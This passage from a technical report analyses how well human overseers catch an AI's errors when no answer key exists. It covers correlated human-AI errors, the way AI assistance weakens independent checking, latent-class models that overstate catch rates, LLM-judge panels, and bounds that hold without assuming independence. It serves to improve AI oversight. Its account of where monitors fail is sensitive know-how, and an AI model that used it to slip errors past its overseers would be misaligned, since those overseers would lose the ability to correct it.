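The 0.41 may not apply directly to an override log. It describes a committee of three, and voting removes mistakes peculiar to one person while keeping those that most people make. On the deception items, the published accuracies imply a correlation with Sonnet of 0.41 for committees but 0.32 for individual raters. The researchers also chose hard tasks, leaving out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. They required only that the answer keys be 90% accurate, and when a key is wrong and both raters are right, the item counts as a shared error. Shi and colleagues themselves call one of the keys debatable, which says that a robot should refuse to slice a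 potato without guidance.

Results on other tasks vary. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models whether photographs of things like damaged goods were real or AI-generated. The correlation between errors was 0.26 to 0.34 for people and models, and 0.66 to 0.84 for pairs of models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. Tan and colleagues call the human and model errors "largely uncorrelated", which seems to understate the overlap. The people and the best model were each wrong on about 35% of images. At that rate, a correlation of 0.30 raises the share of images that both get wrong from the 13% expected under independence to 20%.

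Some human-AI pairs may make mistakes almost independently. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two fine-tuned language models, treated as a pair, and the majority of 48 experts judged 89 research pitches in management. The model pair and the expert majority were both wrong on 20 pitches, compared with 19 expected if their errors were independent. With so few pitches, however, this result is also quite compatible with a true correlation of 0.2.

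### What AI assistance does to the overlap

Shi and colleagues also collected judgments from people who had AI help. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Committee accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
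| Sonnet's candidate answers: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the people who had help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Their error correlation with Sonnet, calculated with the joint-error formula, rose from 0.39 to 0.62, which made them about as poor a check on Sonnet as Gemini was.

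Showing alternatives did little to prevent this. On some deception items, Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Of the responses to those items that used a listed candidate, only 11% used the right one, even though nobody could see which answer Sonnet preferred. The rationales may have persuaded people, or the features that misled Sonnet may have misled them too.

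Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned participants at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks without help. On two datasets, the Sonnet and Gemini answers used for scoring came from versions with web search, but the versions that assisted people couldn't search the web, so the scored answer was not always the advice people saw.

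Other evidence makes the general pattern believable. The endoscopists described earlier caught fewer of the AI's errors after seeing its answers, in a comparison of the same people on the same cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on items it got wrong. This result is milder because the help didn't reduce the number of corrections, but it again benefited people mainly where the model was already right.

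### How shared errors pass for accuracy

Without AI help, people and Sonnet were both right or both wrong on 71.8% of items. An analyst with no answer key might treat this as the agreement rate on a yes-or-no task. The earlier equation for equally accurate, independent raters, $a^2+(1-a)^2 = 0.718$, would then give an accuracy of *a* = 83% for both, about 20 points too high. For people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, the same method gives 90%, although they were slightly less accurate than people without AI help.

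This calculation doesn't appear in Shi and colleagues' paper, and it is only an illustration, because not all of their tasks have two options. When there are more, two raters can both be wrong and still disagree. But three of the datasets do have two options, and their test items allow a fairer version:

| | Is the message deceptive? | Should the robot refuse? | Which reply did the user prefer? |
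|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 46.9% | 84.7% | 46.1% |
| Sonnet's accuracy | 46.6% | 78.3% | 53.4% |
| Both wrong | 38.5% | 11.7% | 29.6% |
| Both wrong if independent | 28.4% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| Error correlation | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Agreement | 70.5% | 86.4% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 82% | 93% | 71% |

On the deception items, people and Sonnet both did slightly worse than chance, but the analyst would have estimated their accuracy at 82%. The robot tasks have the highest correlation but a smaller overestimate, because the two made fewer errors there to share.

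### Who gains when only some raters share errors

With three raters, shared errors can also change who looks best. In the earlier example, overseer A, overseer B and the AI had *J* values (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.80. Suppose A and the AI now make some of the same mistakes, while everyone's error rates stay as they were and B's errors remain independent. The covariance between A and the AI rises from 0.096 to 0.116, which takes an error correlation of about 0.26 within each true class. Keep the prevalence at 20%, so that π(1−π) = 0.16. The three-rater formula then gives

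$$J_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.060 \times 0.116}{0.064 \times 0.16}} = 0.82, \qquad J_B = \sqrt{\frac{0.060 \times 0.064}{0.116 \times 0.16}} = 0.45,$$

and 0.88 for the AI. A and the AI seem to have improved, and B seems to have got worse, although nobody's accuracy has changed. The covariance between A and the AI is in the numerator of both their formulas and in the denominator of B's. Estimating the prevalence from the same data wouldn't help much: if the correlation is the same in both classes, the estimate comes out at 21%, and the *J* values barely move.

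The catch rates are further off:

| | True *J* | Estimated *J* | True catch rate | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.75 | 0.82 | 72% | 95% |
| Overseer B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 84% | 86% |
| AI | 0.80 | 0.88 | | |

The AI is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 items. A was wrong on 8 of those 100 when her errors were independent of the AI's, and she is now wrong on 28. Her true catch rate has therefore fallen from 92% to 72%, while the estimate has risen to 95%. B is now better than A at catching this AI's errors, but an organisation that trusted the estimates might well retrain B and put A in charge of the most important cases.

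The bias favours whichever raters share errors. If A and B had learned the same bad habits on a training course and the AI had not, A and B would seem more reliable than they are, and the AI less reliable.

### When latent-class models overstate accuracy

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives conditions under which the bias can go only one way. Write *U* for the class the model finds and *V* for the true class. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, he shows that a rater's true false-positive and miss rates are at least as high as the model's figures if:

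1. the rater does no worse than chance at identifying *U*, so that the model's false-positive rate and miss rate add up to at most 1; and
2. once *U* is fixed, *V* tells us nothing more about how the raters will label the item.

The proof takes one line. Let α be the model's false-positive rate, β its miss rate and *m* the share of truly negative items that the model places in the positive class. Under the second condition,

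$$\text{true false-positive rate} = (1-m)\,\alpha + m\,(1-\beta).$$

This is an average of α and 1−β. The first condition implies that 1−β is at least α, so the average is also at least α. The same argument applies to misses.

The earlier drug-policy example satisfies both conditions, because the raters respond only to whether a post names a drug. Of the 900 posts that don't sell drugs, 100 name one, so *m* is 11%. Overseer A's false-positive rate is 5% according to the model, but under the actual policy it is 0.89 × 5% + 0.11 × 80%, or 13%.

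The second condition fails when some raters, such as overseer B, follow the truth more closely than others. The class the model finds includes some of the errors that A and the AI share, but B's answers still depend on the truth, so the model overstates her error rates. An analyst can check the first condition from the fitted model but needs ground truth to check the second.

Many models also include features of the item, such as its difficulty or the AI's confidence. Spencer extends the result to these models, but with more assumptions and a weaker guarantee. The features must be unrelated to the truth once *U* is fixed, and any unmeasured influence on the labels must be unrelated to both classes. Even then, the true error rate can be lower than the estimate, by up to an amount the analyst can calculate from the data. In an analysis of 271 criminal trials, juries convicted an estimated 25%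 of defendants who should have been acquitted, and judges would have convicted an estimated 37%. If the assumptions hold, and sampling error aside, the true rate could be at most 0.3 percentage points lower for juries, but up to 18 points lower for judges, which is about half the estimate.

Spencer also cites a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers asked them three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade, then checked the answers against the registrar's records.

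| | Miss rate from the latent-class model | Miss rate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 2% | 26% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45% | 59% |
| What was your worst grade? | 1% | 25% |

Someone who conceals or forgets a D when answering one question will probably do so again on the next, and the model treats this consistency as accuracy. Both methods gave false-positive rates of around 1–3%, so only the estimates of the miss rates were affected.

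These results apply to error rates, not numbers of errors, because the model may also get the prevalence wrong. It can underestimate both of a rater's error rates and still overestimate how many false positives she produces.

### Panels of language models

Other AI models tend to share errors with the AI under review. Using them as the extra raters, to avoid the expense of blind human readings, therefore puts the human in overseer B's position.

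*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes as each other. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are now old, and the trend with accuracy suggests that the errors of current models may overlap more.

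Kim and colleagues also tried grading models against another model's answers. This overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models, because their mistakes counted as correct whenever the reference model had made the same ones. It underestimated models more accurate than the reference model, because they got no credit for correctly answering questions it had got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. He had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. For *k* raters with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, a formula from survey sampling gives

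$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

With *k* = 9 and $\bar\rho$ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By the same formula, Sonnet and an unassisted human committee in Shi and colleagues' study were together equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and Sonnet and Gemini to 1.25.

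The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Item difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

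The Dawid-Skene model did little to correct this. Kohli fitted it to four datasets, and at best it closed 10.5% of the gap between majority voting and independent judges. On the sentence task it got 70.7% of items right, which was worse than majority voting. Weighting each model by its accuracy against the answer key raised the panel's score on that task by only 0.2 points.

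## Modelling shared errors, and testing the model where the truth is known

An analyst who suspects that an overseer and an AI share errors can add those shared errors to the latent-class model. Medical statisticians have developed several ways to do this, but each adds unknowns to estimate, and most override logs provide few numbers beyond those needed to fit the model without shared errors.

### Four ways to relax independence

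The most direct way is to add a covariance for a chosen pair of raters. If overseer A and the AI share errors on positive items, then

$$P(\text{both yes}\mid\text{positive}) = Se_A\,Se_{AI} + c, \qquad P(\text{both no}\mid\text{positive}) = (1-Se_A)(1-Se_{AI}) + c,$$

and each kind of disagreement becomes less likely by *c*. The two sensitivities stay the same. The covariance can't exceed the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two, which is 0.08 for sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.90. Negative items need a covariance of their own.

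A random effect suits cases where some items are harder for everyone. Each item gets a hidden difficulty score $s_i$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and rater *j*'s sensitivity on item *i* becomes

$$Se_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j+\beta_j s_i)}}.$$

Specificity has the same form with its own α and β. When β = 0, the raters are independent again. When β = 1 and sensitivity is 65% on the median item, sensitivity ranges from 48% to 78% over the middle half of items. The model estimates only how widely difficulty varies, so the number of unknowns doesn't grow as the log gets longer. But α describes the median item, while a catch rate depends on the average over all items. When β = 1, a rater who is right 90% of the time on a negative item of median difficulty is right on only about 87% of all negatives.

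Another option is to allow more than two latent classes. With *K* classes, and $\theta_{jk}$ for the chance that rater *j* says yes to an item of class *k*,

$$P(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_j \theta_{jk}^{\,y_j}(1-\theta_{jk})^{1-y_j}.$$

*Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile* uses four classes: no bacterium, a harmless strain, a strain with the toxin gene, and toxin present. The researchers knew which substance each test detects, so they could specify in advance which classes each test should flag. An analyst of override logs rarely knows this much. She would also have to decide which classes count as truly positive, and her choice would not affect the model's fit.

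A shared confounder is something other than the truth that sways several raters at once, such as a confident tone. In the simplest model, the true class and the confounder each take two values, which gives four classes, one for each combination.

The table counts the unknowns for yes-or-no items, including the original sensitivities, specificities and prevalence.

| | 3 raters | 4 raters | 5 raters |
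|---|---|---|---|
| Free numbers in the data | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Independence | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Covariances for one pair, both classes | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Covariances for every pair, both classes | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Random effect, same strength for all raters | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Random effect, own strength for each rater | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| One extra class | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Shared confounder | 15 | 19 | 23 |

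With three raters, the data can't determine any of the dependence models unless the analyst fixes some parameter values using outside information. With four, a model with an extra latent class has few enough parameters, but Goodman showed that it still has infinitely many solutions. Five raters could in principle be enough for most of the dependence models.

### CARE: separating quality from a shared confounder

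Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed a confounder model for panels of language models that grade other models' answers. Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which they split into two parts,

$$\Theta = S - L.$$

*S* has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. *L* has low rank and represents hidden influences that affect many judges. One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest direction in *L* as quality and weights the judges by it. The other, CARE-Tensor, uses *S* to sort the judges into three groups, with no strong links between groups. It then recovers the four combinations of quality and confounder from the groups' third moments, much as the three-rater solution recovers prevalence.

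By default, both versions treat the strongest hidden influence as quality. If length swayed the judges more than quality did, CARE would output length as its estimate of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when this seems likely.

They tested the method on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On six of these, the judges either looked for toxic comments (CivilComments) or compared two texts, and the researchers scored the combined verdicts against human labels:

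| Accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting and Dawid-Skene on all six of these datasets. Dawid-Skene did about 15 points worse than majority voting on the two PKU datasets, which is a warning about fitting it to judges with shared errors. CARE-SVD was less dependable on these datasets, but it had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, is for CARE-SVD relative to majority voting on one of the datasets with numerical scores. Relative to a simple average of the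 scores, the reduction on that dataset was 9%.

An override log seldom has enough raters for CARE-Tensor. The method uses only the judges' average scores in each of four states, so a group of *m* judges has a Kruskal rank of at most *m*. Kruskal's condition guarantees a solution only if the ranks of the three groups add up to at least 10, which requires at least ten judges. Zhao and colleagues measured whether the combined verdicts were right, but verdicts can be right even when the estimates of each judge's error rates are poor.

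### Predicting what a panel of experts would say

Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, avoided the hidden truth altogether. Their target is the majority vote of a fixed panel, and they try to predict it from as few votes as possible. For yes-or-no items, each expert and each AI has a log-odds of saying yes, and these vary together from item to item:

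$$(z_1,\dots,z_{H+M}) \sim N(\mu,\Sigma),$$

where *H* is the number of experts and *M* the number of AIs. The AI's log-odds are visible in its stated confidence. An expert's are hidden, and only her vote is visible. With five radiologists and one AI, the model has six means, six variances, 15 correlations and a correction for over- or underconfidence, so 28 unknowns. A prior on the correlations keeps the early estimates from swinging too widely.

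For each new item, the method simulates the missing votes, queries the expert whose vote would be most informative about the majority, and stops when the estimated chance of a wrong prediction is low enough. On chest X-rays, it needed an average of 2.55 votes out of five to predict every majority correctly. The best alternative, which modelled the experts as interchangeable, needed 3.16. On colon images with three pathologists, the figures were 1.58 and 1.82. The method's estimates of its own error were generally accurate to within one percentage point.

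This could make a panel much cheaper to use as a reference standard for overseers. Correlations between votes are easier to estimate than error rates, because the votes are on record. But when most of the panel makes the same mistake, the method still treats it as the right answer, so it would overstate the catch rate of an overseer who trained with the panel.

### Structures that fit equally well

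The data may not be enough to choose among the dependence models. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that models with different dependence structures can fit almost equally well but give different estimates of accuracy.

The earlier three-rater example shows how large the difference can be. Overseer A and the AI shared errors, with a correlation of 0.26 within each true class, while overseer B's errors were independent. Suppose the analyst knows that A and the AI may share errors but doesn't know how many, so she tries several correlations and estimates everything else, including prevalence, from the data:

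| Assumed error correlation between A and the AI | AI's error rate | A's catch rate | A's false-override rate | B's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 95% | 6% | 84% |
| 0.10 | 8.2% | 86% | 6% | 84% |
| 0.26 (true) | 10.0% | 72% | 6% | 84% |
| 0.40 | 12.5% | 59% | 6% | 86% |

Every row reproduces all seven observed numbers exactly, so even a million more items wouldn't show which one is right. A's catch rate could be anywhere from 59% to 95%, and whether she is better or worse than B depends on a number the analyst has to supply.

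A's false-override rate hardly changes, though. Shared errors are among the items on which A and the AI agree. Reclassifying a few dozen of these from "both right" to "both wrong" barely shrinks the large pool of correct AI outputs, but it can add a lot to the small pool of AI errors. An organisation may therefore learn how often an overseer overrides correct outputs long before it learns how many errors she catches.

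### Why fit tests miss the problem

With four raters, the independence model leaves six numbers to spare, so the analyst can test it. The usual test compares the observed count *O* of each answer pattern with the count *E* that the model predicts:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated data resembling three medical studies and found that tests for misfit often miss shared errors at typical sample sizes. The standard critical values are also unreliable when some answer patterns are rare. In that case, simulating the test's distribution from the fitted model (a parametric bootstrap) works better.

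A check for shared errors can also point to the wrong raters. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four diagnostic tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only on people with the disease. They fitted the independence model to each dataset and looked for pairs of tests whose correlation the model failed to reproduce. This check flagged the correct pair 12% of the time and tests 3 and 4, which did not share errors, 65% of the time.

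In one of their settings, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The independence model predicted 86% by overestimating the sensitivity of both tests. But its estimates also implied that tests 3 and 4 would agree 79% of the time, when they actually agreed 82%, so the misfit appeared between tests 3 and 4 instead of tests 1 and 2. The check found the right pair in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two.

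So if A and the AI share errors, the software may well flag two other overseers instead. Adding a covariance for those two would not account for the errors that A and the AI share. Across all the simulations, the 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 18% of the time. Larger samples made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

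Some violations of the model's assumptions cannot be detected from its fit. Suppose that, in the original three-rater example with no shared errors, 20 of every 1,000 items are harmful in a way that neither the overseers nor the AI can recognise, so they label these items exactly as they label harmless ones. The two-class model still fits perfectly and estimates A's catch rate at 92%. In fact, the AI is wrong on 116 items and A catches 91 of them, or 78%. In an evaluation of leptospirosis tests in Tanzania, statisticians likewise found that extra classes of patients could bias the estimates substantially without routine fit tests detecting them.

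### What can narrow the choice

More raters help, provided they don't all share the same errors. With five raters, a model that assumes independent errors has 20 degrees of freedom left over, enough to rule out some structures. The most valuable addition is someone whose mistakes have different causes, such as a blind reader from another team who learned the work from a different guide.

Informative priors are a weaker remedy. An analyst could take a prior for the correlation from Shi and colleagues, who found values between 0.18 and 0.56 for people and Sonnet on three two-option tasks. But with three raters, every correlation in the table fits equally well, so the data can't correct a bad prior. The interval for A's catch rate would mostly reflect the analyst's prior, and she should at least say so when she reports it.

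Knowing the true answers for some items is the strongest remedy, because it gives direct evidence about the items where everyone agrees. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) discuss this remedy in *Latent Class Analysis* for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease for which researchers usually have only three to five imperfect tests.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested how much the choice of dependence structure affects a model's estimates. They simulated groups of 500 people who each took five tests. Four were similar blood tests whose results could depend on a shared random effect, and the fifth, a bacterial culture, was always independent of them. When the blood tests shared errors on infected people and the model left out this dependence, its 95% interval for the culture's specificity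 contained the true value in 8% of simulations. With the right structure, this rose to 97%. The culture's estimate was the worst affected, even though the omitted dependence was among the blood tests.

Allowing for dependence between test results among infected people reduced efficiency by at most 2% when there was no such dependence, so Keddie and colleagues recommend including it even when researchers are unsure. Their most general model, which allowed for dependence among both infected and uninfected people, had convergence problems in 3% to 13% of simulations. Treating the culture test as error-free was worse than wrongly assuming independence.

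This is good advice, but the simulation was kinder than real life. The right structure was always among those fitted, and the models correctly treated one test as independent of the rest. Keddie and colleagues' reanalysis of real data, from 320 patients tested for the bacterial disease melioidosis, was less tidy:

| Dependence among the blood tests | Sensitivity of culture | Specificity of one blood test (ELISA) |
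|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 97% |
| In infected patients | 60% | 97% |
| In uninfected patients | 74% | 88% |
| In both | 67% | 95% |

The last model predicted the data best, with the other two dependence models close behind. It also came closest on the unanimous results. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, while the independence model predicted 49 and the last model 65. Finding more unanimous answers than independence predicts is a good reason to suspect shared errors, even if it doesn't show which raters share them.

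### Checks against known answers

In the survey of Maryland graduates that Spencer cites, the latent-class model understated the miss rates of all three questions but correctly identified the worst one. It also underestimated how many graduates had received a D or an F. The published error rates imply that the model put the figure at 45%, while the records show about 60%. No fit test could have revealed this, because with only three questions the model uses all the degrees of freedom in the data.

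The hearing tests that Pepe and Janes examined show a similar pattern:

| | Miss rate, model | Miss rate, true | False-positive rate, model | False-positive rate, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 16% | 34% | 13% | 40% |
| Test 2 | 24% | 38% | 13% | 36% |
| Test 3 | 10% | 25% | 31% | 54% |

The model ranked the tests correctly by miss rate and identified the one with the most false positives, but it understated every error rate. This doesn't establish that latent-class models can rank overseers, because in both studies all three measures seem to have had similar weaknesses. When only some raters share errors, as A and the AI do, the ranking can be wrong too.

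### Judges and juries

The closest older parallel to an overseer and an AI is a judge and a jury. They hear the same evidence and reach separate verdicts, and usually nobody can establish the truth. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) used the 271 criminal trials mentioned earlier, from four American jurisdictions. While the jury deliberated, the judge recorded the verdict he or she would have given.

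Judge and jury disagreed in 23.1% of cases. If they are equally accurate and err independently, then 2*a*(1−*a*) = 0.231, so each is right 87% of the time. If judges are more accurate than juries, the jury's figure must be lower. Shared errors lower it as well. With an error correlation of ρ, the equation becomes

$$2a(1-a)(1-\rho) = 0.231.$$

Accuracy falls to 73% at ρ = 0.41, the value Shi and colleagues found for people and AI models. Judges and juries hear the same witnesses and may believe the same lies, so a correlation this large between their errors seems plausible.

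Spencer also fitted a latent-class model that included the judge's and jury's ratings of how strong the evidence was, and estimated that about 17% of the juries' verdicts and 12% of the judges' were wrong, with nearly all the judges' errors being wrongful convictions. Gastwirth and Sinclair had earlier applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s. They estimated that juries convicted only 0.9% of defendants who should have been acquitted, compared with Spencer's estimate of 25%. The trials were different, so both estimates could be right, but the older data were also very uninformative. Gastwirth and Sinclair's estimate that judges never made this mistake had a standard error of 40 percentage points.

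Nobody has checked these jury estimates against the truth, and for most trials nobody can, because court records don't show who was actually guilty. It also isn't clear what the right verdict is when a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it. The closest check is *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011), which had 1,318 adults judge five written cases. A related model consistently classified the verdicts that followed from the judge's instructions as correct. This is mildly encouraging, but five written cases can't show whether a model estimates the error rates of real juries accurately.

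Organisations that oversee AI are better placed than courts, because they can usually pay to establish the truth for at least some items.

### A procedure for sensitivity analysis

1. **List who might share errors, and why.** Look for raters who learned from the same guide, an AI trained on an overseer's labels, and missing information that would mislead everyone. Choose the structures from this list, since the pair that a fit test flags is often the wrong one.

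2. **Fit several structures.** Include independence, a covariance between the overseer and the AI, and a random effect for difficulty. If the data can't determine a correlation, fix it at several values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, and refit the model at each.

3. **Report the spread of catch rates.** For overseer A, an honest summary would be "59% to 95%, depending on how many errors she shares with the AI", together with a false-override rate of about 6%. Averaging the rows would hide the uncertainty. Drop a structure only if it fits clearly worse than the others or conflicts with verified answers.

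4. **Simulate logs with plausible shared errors.** Choose a true catch rate and an error correlation, generate many logs of the real size, and fit each structure to them. Record how far off the estimates are and how often the 95% intervals contain the true catch rate. If an interval contains it 18% of the time, don't publish it as a 95% interval.

5. **Compare the predictions with a labelled batch.** Draw a random sample of items on which the overseer and the AI agree, and have someone establish the right answers independently. In A's case, the four rows of the table predict about 2, 5, 13 and 24 shared errors in 400 such items. Finding 12 would make the true row much more believable than the others and would rule out the 95% catch rate.

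## Bounds that hold without assuming independent errors

The analyst's estimates of overseer A's catch rate ranged from 59% to 95% only because she considered error correlations no higher than 0.40 and assumed that overseer B's errors were independent. If she can't defend assumptions like these, she needs bounds that hold however the raters' errors are related.

### Any prevalence fits

Without such limits, the raters' answers reveal nothing about prevalence, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Let $p(u)$ be the share of all items that receive a pattern of answers *u*, and let $q_1(u)$ and $q_0(u)$ be its shares among truly positive and truly negative items. Then

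$$p(u) = \pi\,q_1(u) + (1-\pi)\,q_0(u).$$

Setting $q_1 = q_0 = p$ satisfies this equation for every π from 0 to 1, which completes the proof. The raters might be responding to something unrelated to the truth, in which case their answers would look the same at any prevalence. Adding raters doesn't help, because the proof works for any number of them.

The range doesn't narrow either if we assume, as seems reasonable, that positive items receive at least as many yes answers as negative ones, because the numbers could still be equal. Chen and colleagues also show that, without stronger assumptions, a valid 95% confidence interval for prevalence would have to run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

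The catch rate is no better determined, since the same log fits an overseer who caught every AI error and one who caught none.

### Adding a validated accuracy floor

Narrowing the range takes some ground truth. Suppose a validation study shows that a rater's sensitivity is at least *a* and her specificity at least *b*, and that she says yes on a share *m* of new items. The positives alone must produce a share of at least *a*π yes answers, so π can't exceed *m*/*a*. Her yes answers also can't exceed π + (1−π)(1−*b*), which gives a lower limit:

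$$\frac{m+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \pi \;\le\; \frac{m}{a}.$$

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses that experts had already classified as toxic or not. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of them toxic. The lower confidence limits were 75.5% for its sensitivity and 82.3% for its specificity, so the prevalence of toxic responses must lie between 0.385/0.823 = 47% and 0.562/0.755 = 74%. The actual prevalence was 65%. The range is wide partly because lower limits alone allow both rates to be as high as 100%. Adding upper limits from the same validation data would narrow it to roughly 60% to 70%.

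Two other language models also labelled the responses, but even the full pattern of agreement among the three models didn't narrow the range beyond what GPT-4's floor already gave. If the researchers had stored only the number of toxic votes for each response, without recording which model gave each one, the range would have widened to between 31% and 79%.

These bounds are stated for language models, but the derivation also applies to people. Three people labelled the same responses, and the first labelled 53.6% of them "toxic", with a measured sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 92.9%. Treating those two rates as minimums puts the true share of toxic responses between 50% and 68%, compared with 50% to 71% when the same method is applied to GPT-4. A person's minimums are less likely than a model's to hold in daily work after a validation study. A fixed version of a language model should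 behave much the same on similar items next month, but a person may be more careful when she knows she is being tested, and may judge differently once she sees the AI's answer. An organisation should therefore measure an overseer's minimum sensitivity and specificity under her normal working conditions.

A similar bound applies to the catch rate. The override rate *r* equals *es* + (1−*e*)*f*, whatever the dependence between errors. If validation shows that the AI's error rate is at most $e_{max}$ and the false-override rate is at most $f_{max}$, and *r* is larger than $f_{max}$, then

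$$s \ge f_{max} + \frac{r-f_{max}}{e_{max}}.$$

In the example where overseer A and the AI share errors, they disagree on 12.4% of items. If the AI's error rate is at most 11% and A's false-override rate is at most 7%, A's catch rate must be at least 0.07 + 0.054/0.11 = 56%. The true value is 72%. The bound is sensitive to these limits and falls to 45% if they are raised to 12% and 8%.

### What disagreement alone proves

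When two raters disagree on a two-option item, exactly one of them is wrong. Let *d* be the share of items on which they disagree, $e_1$ and $e_2$ their error rates, and $e_{12}$ the share on which both are wrong. Then

$$e_1+e_2 = d + 2e_{12} \ge d.$$

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, gives an equivalent equation and credits it to earlier work by Platanios and colleagues. It follows that at least one rater is wrong on at least *d*/2 of the items.

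The sum can be much larger than *d*, because shared errors don't show up as disagreement. On Shi and colleagues' deception items, people and Sonnet disagreed 29.5% of the time, so their error rates had to add up to at least 29.5%. The actual sum was 106.5%. If two raters agree on everything, *d* is zero and any error rates satisfy the bound.

The same counting shows that the two error rates can't differ by more than *d*. This is useful when one of them is known. If an AI is wrong on 5% of items and an overseer overrides 3%, between 2% and 8% of the final decisions are wrong.

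### Alarms from listing every possible evaluation

Corrada-Emmanuel has studied since 2023 how much more can be learned from such counts. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) still assumed independent errors, but used impossible results as a warning that the assumption was false. On a finite test, every accuracy is a ratio of whole numbers and lies between 0 and 1, so an estimate of 104%, or one containing an unresolved square root, must be wrong. The square root is a much less informative warning than the 104%, because even raters with unrelated errors rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample.

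In later work he drops the independence assumption and lists every evaluation that fits the observed counts. For one rater answering yes-or-no items, an evaluation consists of the number of items whose correct answer is yes, the number of those she got right, and the number of the other items she got right. With ten items there are 286 possible evaluations, but only 35 fit if she said yes four times and no six times.

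Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, turned this into an alarm. The user chooses a standard, such as being right on more than half of the items in each class. For every possible number of truly positive items, the program checks whether all the raters could meet the standard. If no number allows it, the alarm sounds. At least one rater must then be below the standard, but the alarm doesn't show which one.

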